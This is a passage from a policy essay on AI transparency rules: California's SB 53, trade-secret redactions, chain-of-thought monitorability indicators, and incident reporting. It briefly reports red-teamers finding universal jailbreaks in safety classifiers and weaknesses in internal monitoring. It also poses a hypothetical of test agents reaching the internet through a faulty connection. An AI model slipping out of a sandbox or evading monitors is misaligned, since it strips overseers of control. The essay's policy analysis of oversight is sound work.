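The law would have to remove more than 89% of the legal cost before reporting became cheaper than hiding. If auditors raised the chance of discovery to one in two, hiding would cost $5.5 million, and removing slightly more than 45% of the legal cost would be enough. Legal protection therefore works much better alongside audits or larger penalties for concealment.

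### Showing dangerous details to a few people

The security risk of a disclosure depends on who reads it, so a developer can give different readers different amounts of detail. The public might get a safeguard's overall success rate, accredited researchers the test method, and a few vetted assessors the safeguard itself.

Some developers already give outside testers access to systems they don't make public. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their safety classifiers. The testers found ways around the classifiers, including universal jailbreaks (tricks that work on almost any request), and the companies used the results to strengthen them. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues. Publishing the same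 details would have let attackers look for the weaknesses too.

An assessor can also tell the public whether to believe a document that the public can't read in full. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the assessors worked from an unredacted copy and commented on what Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which also drew on non-public material, found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had invited that review, but a company that expected a bad verdict might not invite one.

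California has started to build a supply of AI assessors without requiring developers to use them. SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026 according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), lets the state approve independent verification organisations to examine AI models. According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), the approval criteria are due in May 2027 and audits under the law are voluntary. If someone sues over harm from the AI, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability, which gives developers a modest legal reason to volunteer. Another new law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register from 2029 but does not require developers to hire them.

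### Less paperwork for small companies

Templates and size thresholds address preparation cost. SB 53 lets a developer include its transparency report in a system card it already planned to publish. For internal models, Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest that a developer publish a redacted version of the quarterly summary it already sends to the state.

The right threshold is less clear. An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue cutoff for large developers at $100 million, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added to avoid overburdening startups. The final law raised it to $500 million. Revenue is a sensible measure of whether a company can afford lawyers, but it doesn't reliably show whether the company's model is dangerous. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too. From 2027, the state's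 Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and it could use this review to reconsider the compute threshold that many of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below.

### Making companies justify secrecy

Each of these tools leaves the developer some room to claim that a fact is a trade secret. American chemical law shows what happens when nobody checks such claims.

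The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let manufacturers mark much of what they sent the Environmental Protection Agency as confidential. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that about 95% of companies' notices about new chemicals contained some information they claimed as confidential. The EPA didn't have the staff to examine most of these claims. It challenged about 14 a year, and the companies withdrew nearly all of those. The EPA chose claims it already doubted, so the rest may have been sounder, but the withdrawals suggest that companies often claimed secrecy because they had nothing to lose by it.

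Congress tightened the law in 2016. Companies must now justify most confidentiality claims in writing when they file them, including why disclosure would harm them competitively. The EPA must review nearly all claims that hide the identity of a chemical on the market, and at least a quarter of most other claims. A company that hides an identity has to publish a generic name describing the chemical's structure. Protection expires after ten years unless the company justifies it again. Health and safety studies get little protection.

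The results so far are encouraging but incomplete. By February 2019 the EPA had sorted the chemicals in its inventory into active and inactive, and manufacturers had to renew their claims to keep an active chemical's identity secret. About 81% of active chemicals (32,898 of 40,655) had public identities. That share isn't directly comparable with the old system's because it excludes tens of thousands of chemicals that nobody had recently made or imported. In April 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA had wrongly stopped asking companies whether rivals could work out a chemical's identity by reverse engineering. The first ten-year terms ended only in June 2026, so there is almost no record of what happens when claims expire.

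SB 53 has a weaker version of these rules. Developers have to justify their redactions, but the law doesn't provide for routine review or an expiry date. Martinez (2025) adds that developers can't be sure which justifications will be enough, especially when the secret belongs to another company that shared it under a confidentiality agreement.

In 2025, Hattingh proposed that developers send their redactions and reasons to the attorney general. If the attorney general challenged a redaction, the developer could defend it or suggest another way to inform the public before publishing a corrected version. Hattingh would also bar developers from using trade secrecy to withhold anything the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk, though they could still withhold it for security reasons. California and Pennsylvania already limit trade-secret protection for some health and safety information.

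Keller and Aplin (2026), in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, are more sceptical of such exceptions, which they expect to be uncertain, too broad and ineffective. They prefer to involve third parties who act for the public. The two approaches are compatible, since someone has to decide what the public needs to know, and an independent panel might do that better than an elected attorney general who is suing the company.

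A sensible form for AI would borrow the EPA's question about reverse engineering. Few developers could honestly claim that a system prompt is hard to recover. Expiry should also come much sooner than ten years. If training methods lose value as quickly as fracking recipes did, one or two years would probably be enough for most of them. A developer with a longer-lived secret could apply to renew.

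### Asking for a measurement

A regulator may not need developers to disclose a model's raw chain of thought, which they hide because rivals can train on it. Developers could instead disclose a score for how well overseers can catch bad behaviour by reading the chain of thought, since rivals can't train on a score. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) is about whether overseers can still catch bad behaviour this way.

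Davies and an earlier co-author rated 21 possible disclosures on criteria such as how much each would reveal, whether outsiders could verify it and how likely companies were to accept it. Davies and Bearman recommend five indicators and compare them with what three leading developers had published by mid-October 2026.

| Indicator | What it would reveal | What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose |
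|---|---|---|
| Access to raw reasoning and model design, for qualified outsiders | Whether the model still needs to write out its reasoning | Partial |
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the reasoning, from 0 to 4 | Partial; Google uses this kind of scale |
| Faithfulness | Whether the written reasoning matches how the model reached its answer | Partial; nobody reports a full set of tests |
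| Detection | What share of harmful behaviour the monitoring misses | Partial, on differing tests |
| Uplift | How much reading the reasoning helps, compared with watching actions alone | Full |

Uplift is the easiest measure to explain. If a monitor catches 60% of harmful behaviour when it sees only a model's actions, and 85% when it can also read the model's reasoning, the uplift is 25 percentage points. If the uplift fell to five points, regulators would know that reading the reasoning no longer helps much.

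Testing whether a chain of thought is faithful takes several methods because it can mislead in several ways. Researchers can add a hint to a question and check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint when it affects the answer. They can alter the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes, as it should if the model relies on what it wrote. They can also reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. If the model then does worse, the original wording may have carried hidden information.

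Only the first indicator involves disclosing the sensitive material itself, and only to a few outsiders, who need it to check the other four. Google DeepMind has said it may share raw reasoning where that is proportionate to a specific purpose. Anthropic would generally try to share facts about a model's architecture that are highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns of a high risk of accidental leaks. Ryan Greenblatt and two co-authors have proposed that a developer report the length of the longest computation its model can perform without writing down any readable step. An outsider would verify this figure, which could replace some of the sensitive detail.

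Davies and Bearman leave the choice of tests to developers so that better methods can replace old ones and companies find it harder to train for a particular test. But this also lets a developer pick the test that makes its model look best, and Davies and Bearman acknowledge that companies are already hard to compare because their methods differ. A regulator could require one common test a year and let developers add their own.

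Publishing a bad safety result doesn't fix the underlying problem. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, drew criticism for it, and still released the model.

Charnock and colleagues take a similar approach to models used internally. They think four questions offer the most benefit for the least burden:

- Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor, and what will it do if it sees them? OpenAI has described its internal monitoring and who handles an alert.
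- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones? Anthropic announced Mythos's leap in hacking before releasing the model.
- What safeguards apply to internal use? Anthropic says it tested Mythos's alignment for 24 hours before allowing wide internal use.
- What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how? OpenAI has said that its coding agent helped monitor and debug a training run, which shows that AI does some of this work but not how much of it people check.

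One proposal would have developers answer questions every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, because companies publish system cards only when they release a model.

Neither proposal does much to reduce the legal risk of disclosure. If a developer discloses that humans review only 3% of changes, a plaintiff could cite that figure in a lawsuit, even though it gives rivals nothing to copy.

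### Who receives the information and who checks it

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which led to SB 53, covers public transparency, outside risk assessment, whistleblowers and the reporting of harmful events. According to *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a summary by the law firm FBM, public disclosure might include internal red-teaming results (what a company finds when it attacks its own model), and the state could set up a public registry of incidents.

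A month later, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed a lighter system for only the largest developers. Each would publish a safety framework and system cards, with sensitive information redacted, and certify that it was following its framework. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower laws would protect employees who reported it.

In *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on carrying out SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) support letting companies design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. They say California still needs stronger outside evaluation and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

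| Proposal | What the public receives | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* | Risks and safety findings, and possibly a registry of incidents | Outside assessors, with help from whistleblowers |
| Anthropic | A safety framework and system cards | The company, under penalty for lying |
| Singer and colleagues | Companies' safety practices and the evidence behind them, while serious incidents go to the government | Government bodies, supported by outside evaluators |

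Anthropic's version would burden developers least, since the leading companies already published most of what it would require. Self-certification adds legal risk only if someone discovers that the certificate is false. SB 53 has much the same gap. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

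California may soon close this gap. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger rules. Under their recommendations, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum standards, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and widen incident reporting. These are only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

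Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework nationally. The federal government has so far opposed that approach, and Moses notes that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's access to unreleased safeguards depends on companies' cooperation, so developers can decline tests they object to.

### One near miss, disclosed four ways

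Suppose a developer discovers that agents in a hacking test reached the internet through a faulty connection for six hours. The agents didn't enter anyone else's systems, and the developer repairs the fault within a week. SB 53 probably doesn't require the developer to report this, because nobody was hurt and the agents didn't deceive the developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

| What the developer does | What the public gains | What the public loses |
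|---|---|---|
| Publishes the full account and logs at once | The whole story, which outsiders can check | Some security, if other developers have the same fault |
| Publishes a short summary at once | The company's name and the basic facts | The means to judge how serious it was |
| Files a confidential report only | A regulator that may notice a pattern | Any way to tell whether the regulator did anything |
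| Files a confidential report, with a public summary after six months | The name, cause and repair, eventually | Six months' warning, and the means to check the summary |

Full publication gives the public the most information, but it also burdens the developer most, and a company with a choice would probably publish nothing. The realistic alternative to a confidential report is therefore often no report at all.

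The fourth option looks best if the regulator does two things in the meantime. It should warn other developers about the fault within days, without naming the company, since they may be running tests on a similar connection. It should also write the public summary itself, or at least check it against the full report. The developer would find it harder to be vague if it had to answer fixed questions about how long the agents were outside, whether a person or an automated monitor noticed, and whether the repair has held. If the agents had touched an outsider's systems, the developer should have to tell that outsider immediately, whatever the schedule.

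Dropping the company's name from the summary would reduce the legal cost further. SB 53's yearly report on critical incidents, which starts in 2027, will be anonymous and aggregated. But readers could often guess the name, and when they couldn't, customers wouldn't know to avoid a careless company.

If developers had been required to report near misses before the Hugging Face incident, California might have learned in late May that OpenAI's agents were reaching the internet. The state would then have had several weeks to ask questions before the July attack. But developers can only report near misses that their staff recognise, and the OpenAI staff who dealt with the related outage did not recognise this one. The wider duty that OpenAI requested in August would have covered the May events only if the agents had compromised someone else's confidential information.

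### Staff, leaks and free speech

A regulator needs qualified staff to read the reports it collects. If five developers each reported 80 incidents a year, roughly the number California attributes to OpenAI, and each report took two days to review, the work would take 800 days, or about four full-time staff. California can afford four people, but it would be harder to find four who understand frontier models and haven't been hired by AI companies. One contributor to the Carnegie report has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has gone to Anthropic, and a third, an adviser, has gone to OpenAI.

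Confidential files can also leak. An office that holds records of several developers' unfixed weaknesses is a more attractive target than any one of the companies, and SB 53's need-to-know rule protects against curious staff better than against a foreign intelligence service. The most sensitive material should probably stay with the developer, where inspectors can read it. Embedding evaluators within companies, as Davies and Bearman suggest, would allow this, though an evaluator who works there all year may grow too sympathetic to the company.

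Constitutional law limits what a state can make companies publish, and xAI v. Bonta may tighten that limit. Hattingh expects courts to accept requirements to disclose commercial facts reasonably related to safety. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies explain how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because this forced them to express opinions on contested subjects. By that reasoning, a requirement to report the number of incidents is legally safer than a requirement to say whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. Measurements therefore have a legal advantage as well as a competitive one. Hattingh also suggests encouraging voluntary disclosure by offering developers something in return, such as protection from some lawsuits.

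### Why require what is nearly free?

SB 53 requires even smaller frontier developers to publish seven basic items with each new model: the developer's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Most developers would publish nearly all of these anyway, so the requirement may seem pointless.

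Anthropic argues that a law requiring safety frameworks and system cards stops companies from withdrawing them as models become more powerful. The worry is reasonable, since AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its compute and Google published safety results weeks late. A legal minimum also sets a deadline and makes false statements punishable. Because compliance costs developers so little, the minimum is worthwhile even if it achieves little.

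The danger is that legislators stop there. Charnock and colleagues worry that developers could treat any proposed standard as a ceiling, and the carbon tax experiments suggest that officials might too. A federal law could make SB 53's requirements a legal ceiling by adopting them and barring states from also requiring audits or named data sources. Newsom asked Congress to treat California's framework as a floor, which would leave states free to demand information that companies are less willing to give.
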